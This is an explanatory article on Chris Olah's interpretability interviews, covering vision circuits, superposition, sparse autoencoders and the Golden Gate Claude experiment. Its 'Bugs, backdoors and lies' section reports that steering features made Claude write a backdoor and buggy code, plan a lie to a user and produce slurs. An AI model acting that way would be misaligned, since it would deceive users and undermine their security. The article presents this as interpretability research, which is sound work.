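# Chris Olah's podcast interviews on interpretability and AI safety

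## Who is Chris Olah, and what does he say is inside a neural network?

Chris Olah is a machine learning researcher who co-founded Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. He also helped start mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers examine the numbers that make up a trained neural network to work out what algorithms it runs. He explained this work to a general audience in two long podcast interviews, in 2021 and 2024.

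Olah has no university degree. In 2012 he took a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant for gifted young people who go straight into research or business. He spent four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, where he built tools for visualizing networks and worked on DeepDream, the 2015 program known for its hallucinatory pictures. He then led the interpretability team at OpenAI until December 2020, when he left with several colleagues to start Anthropic. He also co-founded *Distill*, an online journal for clear explanations of machine learning, which published most of the early work described below.

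The first interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, came out in August 2021 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Rob Wiblin, its head of research, was the host. It was Olah's first long interview, running well over two hours, and deals mainly with vision models, the prospects for understanding larger networks, and safety. The second, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, dates from November 2024. Olah speaks with Fridman for just under an hour, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and its researcher Amanda Askell. By then his main subject was language models and how to separate the concepts mixed together in them.

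### Weights as code, training as growth

A neural network is a large calculation made of many small, similar steps. Each unit, or neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. In the vision networks that Olah studied, the neuron outputs this total if it is above zero and outputs zero otherwise. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the output is

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

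where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The output for a particular input is the neuron's activation, and researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. Neurons sit in layers. In a vision network the first layer reads the red, green and blue values of the pixels, and each later layer reads the activations of earlier ones.

The weights start out random. During training, the network processes an example, a formula called the loss measures how far its answer was from the right one, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After many repetitions, the network performs well. The wiring usually stays fixed, and only the weights change. No person chooses the weights, and they come with no explanation of what they do.

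Nobody knows how to write a program by hand that recognises what is in a photograph, yet people can train a neural network that does it. Olah's starting question is how the network does it. He told 80,000 Hours that if an alien organism with such abilities had landed on Earth, biologists would be fighting each other for the right to study it.

Olah has two favourite comparisons for a neural network. The first is a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. He sees the weights as the program and the activations as the computer's memory. To know what an instruction does, one has to know what is stored in the memory it works on, just as a weight between two neurons means little until one knows what both neurons respond to. The second, which he used on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is a plant on a trellis. The designers supply the scaffold (the network's architecture)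 and the light the plant grows towards (the training objective), and the resulting network is more like an organism than something they built.

The first image suggests that there is a definite algorithm to recover, but the second suggests that it may look like nothing a programmer would have written. Olah takes that possibility seriously, so he prefers to look at what has formed inside a network before guessing what ought to be there.

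This is also why he leaves saliency maps out of mechanistic interpretability. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's answer, such as the ears and snout in a photograph it labelled "dog". Olah argues that even if the method works, it shows where the evidence was but not what the network did with it. He and his colleagues began using the word "mechanistic" partly to mark this difference.

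### Features and circuits

Olah's basic vocabulary comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay he wrote with Cammarata and other colleagues. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a car wheel. A circuit is a set of features, connected by weights, that carries out a computation. In 2021 Olah said that "feature" most often meant a single neuron. By 2024 he was describing features as idealised neurons that might be spread over many real ones, because many real neurons respond to several unrelated things.

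Most of his examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons that was among the best in 2015. One of its neurons detects cars and has strong connections to neurons in the previous layer that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. Each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the earlier feature appears in a given position, a positive weight there excites the later neuron and a negative weight inhibits it. The car neuron's weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah calls this a crude recipe for a car, but a person can read it from the weights.

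The circuit for dog heads is more elaborate. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The two inhibit each other at each step, since a head can't face both ways. At the end, other neurons take input from both pathways and fire for a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent had found this. The network could have used a simpler detector that responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They also noted that some parts of the head influence the final detectors without passing through either pathway, so the pathways are the main part of the mechanism but not all of it.

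Reading circuits in this way requires knowing what each neuron responds to. One way to find out is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and pick out those that make the neuron fire most strongly. But things occur together in photographs, so a neuron that fires for pictures of dogs might be responding to grass. Feature visualization avoids this problem. It starts from an image of random noise and uses gradient descent to change the pixels, with the weights held fixed, until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. The results look psychedelic, partly because the procedure exaggerates everything that raises the activation. For instance, a line detector may respond more when the two sides of the line differ in colour, whatever the colours are, so the procedure exaggerates that difference.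 Researchers therefore still need the photographs to check how the neuron behaves on ordinary input.

In 2021, Olah described a demanding test of whether researchers understand a circuit. They should be able to set all its weights to zero, write new ones by hand from their theory, and get the same behaviour. They could even splice the handmade circuit into the original network in place of the one it copies.

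The most fully worked-out example is the curve detectors, a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built an artificial version from scratch and compared it with the neurons in InceptionV1 on synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations. The artificial neurons approximated the trained ones. Because the weights rotate along with the angle of the curve, an explanation of one detector largely explains the others, and Olah estimated that this symmetry reduced the work by a factor of about 50.

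This is strong evidence that the proposed algorithm can detect curves, but weaker evidence that the original neurons do nothing else. *Zoom In* reports that the curve detectors also have many smaller weights whose role was not understood. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders, a newer tool that looks for features spread across several neurons, to the same early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family. The neuron-by-neuron inventory had therefore missed some features even in the most closely studied part of the most closely studied network. Olah also told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit his group had carefully understood contained about 50,000 weights, when the largest language models already had hundreds of billions.

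### Neurons that can read

CLIP, which OpenAI released in early 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. Its early layers looked much like those of other vision models, but in layers near the end, Goh, Olah and colleagues found neurons of a kind they had not seen before (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). One fires for photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the written word "spider". Another fires for the colour yellow and for the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Olah picked out a third in the interview as strikingly abstract. It responds to words such as "depression" and "anxiety", to the vocabulary of therapy, to insults like "psycho" and, more weakly, to faces that look sad or stressed. Pictures of sport and exercise lower its activation.

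The CLIP neurons drew attention for their similarity to neurons in the human brain. In 2005 the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quiroga and colleagues reported human neurons that responded to one person, famously Halle Berry, whether in a photograph, a drawing or a written name. Goh and colleagues were wary of calling the CLIP neurons "concept neurons". They thought each one responded to something closer to a topic, since a neuron for Barack Obama also fires a little for Michelle Obama.

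The researchers examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer on CLIP's vision side. They judged 76% interpretable, 18% a mixture of unrelated but recognisable things, and 6% unexplained. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 88%. Some things CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. For example, it can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that the researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and never found one.

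If neurons respond to a written word much as they do to the thing itself, a written label ought to fool the model. The researchers tested this by sticking a note saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Olah thought people were making too much of this as a safety problem, and he expected it might have a fairly easy fix. He valued the experiment as a way to check the researchers' interpretation, because it is easy to fool oneself about what a neuron means, and a prediction about behaviour can turn out wrong.

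It is less clear how much studying the neurons contributed to this prediction. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attack after it became clear that the model was using text to classify images. The finance neuron, which responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", may be a better example. When the researchers added dollar signs to a picture of a poodle, CLIP classified it as a piggy bank, a mistake that would be hard to foresee without having looked at that neuron.

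Researchers had previously found such neurons only in humans, so Olah said that discoveries like this should prompt a systematic review of whether networks might be capable of suffering that matters morally. He claimed no expertise on the question, but he worried that suffering on a server would be invisible and that someone could multiply it with a few keystrokes.

### Do all networks learn the same things?

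Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Olah explains why it matters by comparing it to anatomy, where dissecting one animal is worthwhile largely because other animals have hearts too. *Zoom In* argued that if each network had its own features and circuits, researchers would have to focus on a few models that were especially important to society and hope that these stopped changing every year.

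The evidence in 2020 came from the early layers of vision models. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four networks with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They also found high-low frequency detectors in all four, which respond to busy texture on one side of a small patch of the image and smoothness on the other. These detectors seem to help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah had never heard anyone predict them, which counts against the suspicion that interpretability researchers find only what they are looking for. Some low-level features also formed in networks trained on photographs of places, without cats and dogs in the training data.

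*Zoom In* called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons can fire for the same pictures and still detect different features, such as fur and dogs' bodies. A proper test would first check whether the features are the same across many models, and then whether the same pattern of weights connects them. When Olah told Wiblin a year later that networks were "literally" learning the same weights, he went further than the essay had. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said, more carefully, that the same elements recur "at least to some extent".

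The pattern weakens in the higher layers. Networks trained on places develop neurons for the angle at which a building is viewed, which networks trained on objects and animals lack. Even versions of CLIP differ from one another. Every version that Goh and colleagues examined had a neuron for Donald Trump and one for Australia, but the other people and regions with neurons varied, seemingly in part by chance. Some versions had no neuron for the United Kingdom and apparently folded it into one for Europe. These differences are compatible with a looser form of universality, in which networks learn similar concepts but divide them among neurons differently. They fit less well with the strong form, in which researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features.

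Olah guesses that brains may learn some of the same features as artificial networks. He thinks some ideas, such as a line or a dog, are the most efficient way to describe the world, so any system trained on it will tend to arrive at them. He told Fridman that this was "wild speculation" from a few data points. Curve detectors also occur in monkeys. High-low frequency detectors are more interesting because researchers found them in artificial networks first, and Olah said later work had found them in "rats or mice". *Zoom In* had said in advance that such a discovery would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

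One study that fits his description, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, examined mouse neurons whose patch of the visual field divides into two parts. The researchers ran more than a million cut-outs from photographs of birds through a computer simulation and picked those that excited each neuron most. These were more likely than random cut-outs to contain the edge of an object, and the dividing line within the neuron's patch tended to follow that edge. This is close to what the artificial detectors do, but it concerns what the neurons respond to, and universality in Olah's full sense would also require similar connections.

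The result also may not carry over to people. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* found that the two groups distinguish objects from their backgrounds in different ways. Primates can do it from the way a moving object covers and uncovers the surface behind it. Earlier experiments had shown that mice can do it when the textures differ, but left open whether the mice were picking out objects at all. A detector for changes in texture might therefore matter much more to a mouse than to a person.

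## Why do many neurons have no single meaning, and how can features still be found?

Olah's way of reading circuits works best when each neuron responds to one kind of thing, but many neurons respond to several. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In 2021 Olah listed them among his worries about the approach. He told 80,000 Hours that one theory was that networks have too few neurons to give every concept its own. A bigger network might still have this problem, because it has more neurons but can also use more concepts. He added that "we just don't know why it happens". By the 2024 interview he had an explanation, called superposition, and a method for getting around it.

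Polysemantic neurons make the weights of a circuit hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have three meanings each, the weight between them could reflect any of nine interactions. Some concepts, like San Francisco in CLIP, also seem to have no neuron of their own. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Olah said that after a vision network detects a car, the next layer may spread information about the car across many neurons that mainly detect dogs. Someone inspecting that layer one neuron at a time would miss the car. Researchers also can't understand the layer as a whole, because the number of possible combinations of activations grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so they need to break it into parts that they can understand separately.

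### Concepts as directions

Olah's explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which he calls the core hypothesis of his approach. The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. According to the hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in this space, and moving further in that direction means more of the feature. When several features are present, their contributions add up:

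activations = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature, written as a list of numbers, and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. A feature has its own neuron in the special case where its direction runs along a single axis.

The best-known evidence comes from word2vec, a system that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. It turns each word into a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". This works if gender and royalty have separate directions, so that gender can change while royalty stays the same. Olah also gives the example of "sushi" minus "Japan" plus "Italy", which gives "pizza".

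A network could instead use a non-linear code, in which an activation between 1 and 2 means one thing and an activation between 3 and 4 means something quite different. Olah thinks such a code would be inefficient, with good reason. A neuron's weighted sum measures how far a point lies along a direction, so a later neuron can pick out a feature stored as a direction in one step. Decoding a non-linear representation takes several layers, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues, including Olah, pointed out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

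### Room for more features than neurons

These word lists often have 500 or 1,000 numbers per word. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, 500 dimensions could hold only 500 features. Olah doubts that Italy would be among them, because features like singular, plural, noun and verb would have to come first, yet the arithmetic works for Italy too.

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap slightly. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.04, on a scale where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma implies that, for any fixed limit on overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Olah therefore doubts that the number of directions is what constrains a network. A network also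 needs weights to connect its features, and it has a limited number of them.

When features overlap, one active feature makes others that share part of its direction seem slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. For example, few sentences mention both Japan and Italy. The mathematics of compressed sensing shows that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter one if nearly all the numbers in the long list are zero.

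A small example shows why sparsity matters. Suppose a network stores five features, A to E, in two dimensions, with their directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the current point lies along that feature's direction. A feature active at strength 1 adds 1 to its own reading, 0.31 to the reading of each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 to the reading of each of the other two.

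| Feature | Reading when only A is active | Reading when A and C are active |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, the network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set anything negative to zero, which leaves only A. When A and C are both active, B has the highest reading even though it is inactive, so the same step removes A and C and leaves B. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the rest, an active feature coincides with at least one other only about 4% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴). If each is active 30% of the time, this rises to about 76%, and the scheme is close to useless.

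Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of made-up features, some more important than others, into a shorter list and then reconstruct the original. In one case, a network had two dimensions for five features. When all the features were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Even at that level, about a third of the time that one feature is active, at least one other is active too, so storing the extra features meant fairly frequent interference.

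None of this happened in a version without the final step that sets negative numbers to zero. In that version the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |dᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, |dᵢ| is the length of its direction (1 if the network stores it fully, 0 if it ignores it) and dᵢ · dⱼ measures the overlap between two features. The first sum rewards storing features and the second penalises any overlap, so it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions. Setting negative numbers to zero makes negative overlap free whenever a single feature is active, which explains why opposite pairs appear first.

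A later paper, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), trained similar toy models with 1,000 features. The models stored each feature either almost fully or hardly at all, and tended to keep the more frequent ones. The degree of superposition depended on the data and also on weight decay, a common training setting that pushes weights towards zero.

In Olah's strongest version of the hypothesis, networks use superposition for computation as well as storage, and the network researchers observe is a compressed form of a much larger, sparser one in which every neuron has a clear meaning. In 2021 he had asked whether someone could "unfold" a network into a larger one without polysemantic neurons, and this hypothesis would explain why that could work. He also suspects it explains why attempts to design sparse networks have been disappointing. Gradient descent may already be searching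 through sparse networks and folding the best one into a compact form more efficiently than people can.

The toy models provide some support for this, since small circuits in them computed absolute values while in superposition. But these models are far simpler than a language model, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. The team explained why with the example of a model that has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in just one situation,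 the model is certain of the word there and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. The team concluded that they could not prevent the problem by changing the model's design and would have to separate the features after training.

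### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that does this separating. It takes in the activations of one layer of the model under study and tries to rewrite them as a sum of a few features, drawn from a large set that it learns. It has two steps:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

In the first step, the encoder, x is the list of activations and c is a constant list subtracted from it. The weights eᵢ detect feature i, bᵢ sets how much evidence the feature needs before it switches on, and fᵢ is the feature's activation. In the second step, the decoder, each feature's activation multiplies its direction dᵢ, and the sum x̂ should come out close to x. Training adjusts all of these numbers except x to minimise

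|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, with weight λ. Without the penalty, a set with more directions than neurons could reconstruct the same activations in infinitely many ways. The penalty favors reconstructions with little total feature activation, which in practice means few active features. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making them longer and the activations smaller, without reducing the number of active features.

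Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger algorithms for this kind of problem, partly because those might recover information that the model cannot access. An autoencoder is built much like a layer of the model, so the model can plausibly extract whatever the autoencoder can. Researchers don't tell the autoencoder which features to look for, so they have to work out afterwards what each one means.

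### What came out of a one-layer model

The team tried this on a transformer (the usual design for language models) with one layer of 512 neurons, which was about the simplest language model they did not already understand. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations, and studied a set of 4,096 features most closely.

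One feature in that set responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (pieces of text) but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture, so researchers looking at individual neurons would have missed the feature.

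The team said they chose features like Arabic script because they are easy to check by computer. To judge more typical features, one researcher scored samples of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he could not even guess what the neuron represented, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The samples covered weak activations as well as strong ones, which matters because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one checks only the examples that activate them most. The test was small, with 162 features and neurons and a single judge from the team.

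The method also found distinctions that the researchers had not been looking for. Base64 is a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The smallest autoencoder learned one feature for it, and the one with 4,096 features learned three. One of the three fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responds to Base64 strings that decode into ordinary text. It is harder to say what the model's features are because larger autoencoders split broad features into narrower ones, and the team found no size that was clearly correct. They conjectured that an ideal set of features exists and that smaller autoencoders summarize it.

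To check whether the features were specific to one training run, the researchers trained a second model that differed only in its random starting point. They matched each feature in the first model to the most similar one in the second and compared when the two fired. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. Because both models had the same design and training data, this is only the mildest form of universality, though it fits the looser version described earlier.

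Olah told Fridman that these results were a "non-trivial validation" of both hypotheses. He had half expected the research to end in an explanation of why networks were too hard to understand. The evidence is that so many of the directions have a clear meaning, and that changing them affects the model's output in the expected way, although the autoencoder never saw that output during training. Finding directions is not evidence by itself, because an autoencoder always returns them. When the team scrambled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, they got many features for single words but little else they could interpret.

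Even in this tiny model, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, or 94.5% with the largest set of features. One-layer models are also a favourable case for the linear hypothesis because each feature affects the output almost directly.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had meanwhile applied the same method to models with several layers, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They asked a language model to describe each feature from examples and then to predict, from the description alone, where else it would fire. In early layers, their features scored higher than those from standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one, perhaps because features there are easier to explain by their effect on the output.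 The scores were still modest. For the first five features in one layer, an unselected sample, the correlation between predicted and actual firing ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

### Features that are not single directions

Language models represent some concepts with features that need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that several models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. Two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. The researchers call a feature like this irreducible, meaning that no rotation splits it into two independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds.

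Olah thought such features still count as linear. Engels and colleagues partly agree, since the circle lies in a flat plane and its contribution adds to those of other features. They propose changing the superposition hypothesis so that its basic units can have more than one dimension. A point on a circle takes two numbers to describe, but the sparsity penalty discourages using two features at once, so the autoencoder tends to learn many similar directions around the circle instead. Someone going through its features one by one would see the separate days and could easily miss the circle. The researchers found it by grouping features that pointed in similar directions.

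More recent work also casts doubt on whether the circle is continuous. If it were, the points between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, and Engels and colleagues had suggested that they might represent the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, by moving the activations around the circle while the model ran, a technique known as steering. The model's behaviour changed little near each day, then shifted quickly on the way to the next. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but mentioning a clock time moved the representation by at most 6 degrees, about as far as an irrelevant phrase like "very rainy" did. Steering towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for an event, while steering along a direction outside the circle changed it by one or two hours.

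The weekdays therefore behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. This is closer to Olah's original picture than the circle first suggested, although the days still sit in calendar order, which a plain list of seven features would leave out. The result covers only one concept, and Gupta and colleagues recommend running the same test on other proposed curves.

Truly non-linear representations would be a bigger problem. Olah acknowledged papers that suggested they occur in very small models, and said the question was still unsettled. An earlier network, trained on the board game Othello, seemed to be a counterexample because it did not appear to store the position as directions. Other researchers then found directions by describing each square as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends partly on how one defines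 the features, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

Olah responds to such doubts by saying that a hypothesis can be worth pursuing even if it turns out to be wrong. He borrows an example from his colleague Tom Henighan, a former physicist. Scientists once believed that heat was a substance called caloric, which flowed from hot objects into cold ones. The theory was false, but it was surprisingly hard to disprove, and according to Olah the people who developed the first combustion engines believed in it. He thinks a field benefits when some researchers commit to an idea and pursue it as far as they can, because people learn something even if the idea fails.

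This is a good defence of the research programme, but it also means that finding useful features would not show that a network really contains a definite list of them, just as working engines did not show that caloric existed. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are made of features or features are just a convenient description, though they took the match between features in their two models as a sign that features are more than a quirk of one network.

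## What did the method find inside Claude, and what was Golden Gate Claude?

The one-layer results left open whether sparse autoencoders would work on a model that people use. Olah said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that one-layer models might have been a peculiar case whose lessons didn't carry over to larger ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized commercial model at the time.

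### Scaling up

The team recorded the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. They recorded it at one point, halfway through the model, where they expected to find the most abstract features. The residual stream is smaller than a layer of neurons, so training on it takes less compute, and it collects features that the model has spread over several earlier layers.

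They trained autoencoders of three sizes and counted a feature as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the set | Share dead | Features left (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations from token to token, so the reconstruction missed up to 35%.

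Training runs this large are expensive, so the team used scaling laws to plan them. Tom Henighan, who had worked on the original scaling laws for language models, wanted to know whether autoencoders followed similar ones, and they did. With the best settings for each amount of computation, the loss fell roughly as a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in computation reduced it by about the same proportion. The computation a run needs depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so each amount of computation has a best split between the two. The team used these curves to choose the number of steps for the largest run. But the curves only show how to lower the loss, and Templeton and colleagues had no direct measure of whether people could understand the features, which was their real goal.

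The researchers checked that they could not have found the same features by looking at individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest set, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

### Bugs, backdoors and lies

One feature fired when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It fired for the same mistake in two other programming languages but not in a set of walking directions in English, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also fired when code divided by zero. When the researchers set the feature to three times its normal maximum, Claude responded to a correct program with a made-up error message. When they set it to minus five times that maximum, Claude responded to a faulty program with the answer the program would have produced without the bug.

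Olah described two related features in the interview. The first responds to insecure code and to pictures of people clicking past a browser's security warning. When the researchers forced it on, Claude wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, which can cause a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw. The second responds to backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. Forcing it on made Claude write one, with a variable named "socket_backdoor". Pictures that activated this feature included devices with hidden cameras, which Olah called the physical version of a backdoor. The team had trained the autoencoders only on text, so the response to pictures is good evidence that the feature represents something more general than a set of words.

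Other features respond to lying, secrecy, coups, and people who hide their strength while they wait for an opportunity. When the researchers raised the secrecy feature to five times its maximum, Claude used its scratchpad, a space for reasoning before it answers, to plan a lie to the user. Steering could also make Claude more honest. When asked to forget a word, Claude normally claims that it has, although a transformer can't do this on request. It answered accurately when the researchers raised either a feature for openness and honesty or one for internal conflict, which they had noticed was active just before the false answer.

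Such features are to be expected in a model trained on human writing, which includes many stories of betrayal, and they don't show that Claude is deceptive. Templeton and colleagues distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. They wrote that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, and that the more interesting question was when the features activate.

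### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known feature is harmless and responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers found it by giving the model the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looking at which features were most active on the last word. This feature ranked first. Others in the top five responded to the word "bridge" in several languages and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

They then checked what else activated the top feature. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well about 1,000 examples fitted the description. Nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were on text that included similar bridges and other San Francisco sights. The feature also fired on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages.

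The last step was to fix the feature's activation at a chosen value while the model ran, which amounts to replacing the layer's activations x with

x′ = x + (a − f)d,

where d is the feature's direction, f is the activation it would have had and a is the value the researchers chose. In most conversations f is zero, so this simply adds a large amount of "Golden Gate Bridge" to whatever the model is processing. They set a to ten times the highest activation they had seen in their data, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

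Later that week the company let the public talk to a steered version. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, this model would suggest spending $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison reported in a post, also called *Golden Gate Claude*, that he asked it for names for a pet pelican and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

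The demo was online for 24 hours. In the Fridman episode, Amodei describes it as "half a joke" that ran for "a couple days", while Olah discusses the research behind it. Amodei also says the obsession somehow made the model seem more human than any other version.

The only change to the model was to one feature. Anthropic stressed that nobody had told the model to pretend to be a bridge or trained it on extra text about bridges. This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour as its label suggests, especially since the researchers chose the label from texts where the feature was active and then tested the feature in conversations where it normally would not be.

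Steering is weaker evidence about how the model works when left alone. Setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum takes it far outside the range the model produces on its own. Because the directions of features overlap, a push that large can also register as activity in neighbouring features. The feature's label may also be incomplete. The researchers could check that the bridge was present when the feature fired strongly, but they found it harder to measure whether the feature fires every time the bridge comes up. Steering can also produce behaviour that might never appear otherwise. When the researchers raised a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, but they pointed out that this does not mean the model would say such things in normal use.

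Switching off a feature that is already active is a better test of how Claude normally uses it. The team did this while Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features that contributed most to the answer "Sacramento" were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Lakers. Most of these would have been hard to find by looking for strong activations. The Lakers feature, for example, ranked only 70th by activation strength. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

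### Dark matter and false connections

Olah compares sparse autoencoders to telescopes, which reveal more and fainter stars as they improve. He thinks researchers still see only a small fraction of what is inside the model. He calls the rest a kind of dark matter and worries about what it would mean for safety if researchers remained unable to see much of it.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* gives some idea of how many features the method missed. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest set. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training data. As a rough rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a set with about a billion live features, and the largest set had only 12 million. The team thought the number of features they had found was probably too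 low by orders of magnitude. Finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training the model did.

A missing feature doesn't always mean the model lacks the information. If it has features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", the two together identify New York City, but someone searching for a New York City feature wouldn't find one.

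The other problem Olah raised, interference weights, affects the connections between features. In the earlier example of five features, A to E, spaced around a circle, a neuron in the next layer that is meant to respond only to A would read along A's direction with a weight of 1. B's direction overlaps with A's by 0.31, so the calculated connection from B to this neuron is 0.31, even though it has no purpose. With millions of features, such false connections could hide the real ones. Researchers therefore need more than the features to read a circuit from its weights the way Olah could with InceptionV1's car detector.

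### Tracing a chain of steps

Olah told Fridman that his ultimate goal was to understand the model's computation, beyond its features. Four months later, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which they had developed on an 18-layer model. It follows the influence of features as the model processes a single prompt. This avoids some of the interference because it leaves out connections from features that are inactive on that prompt.

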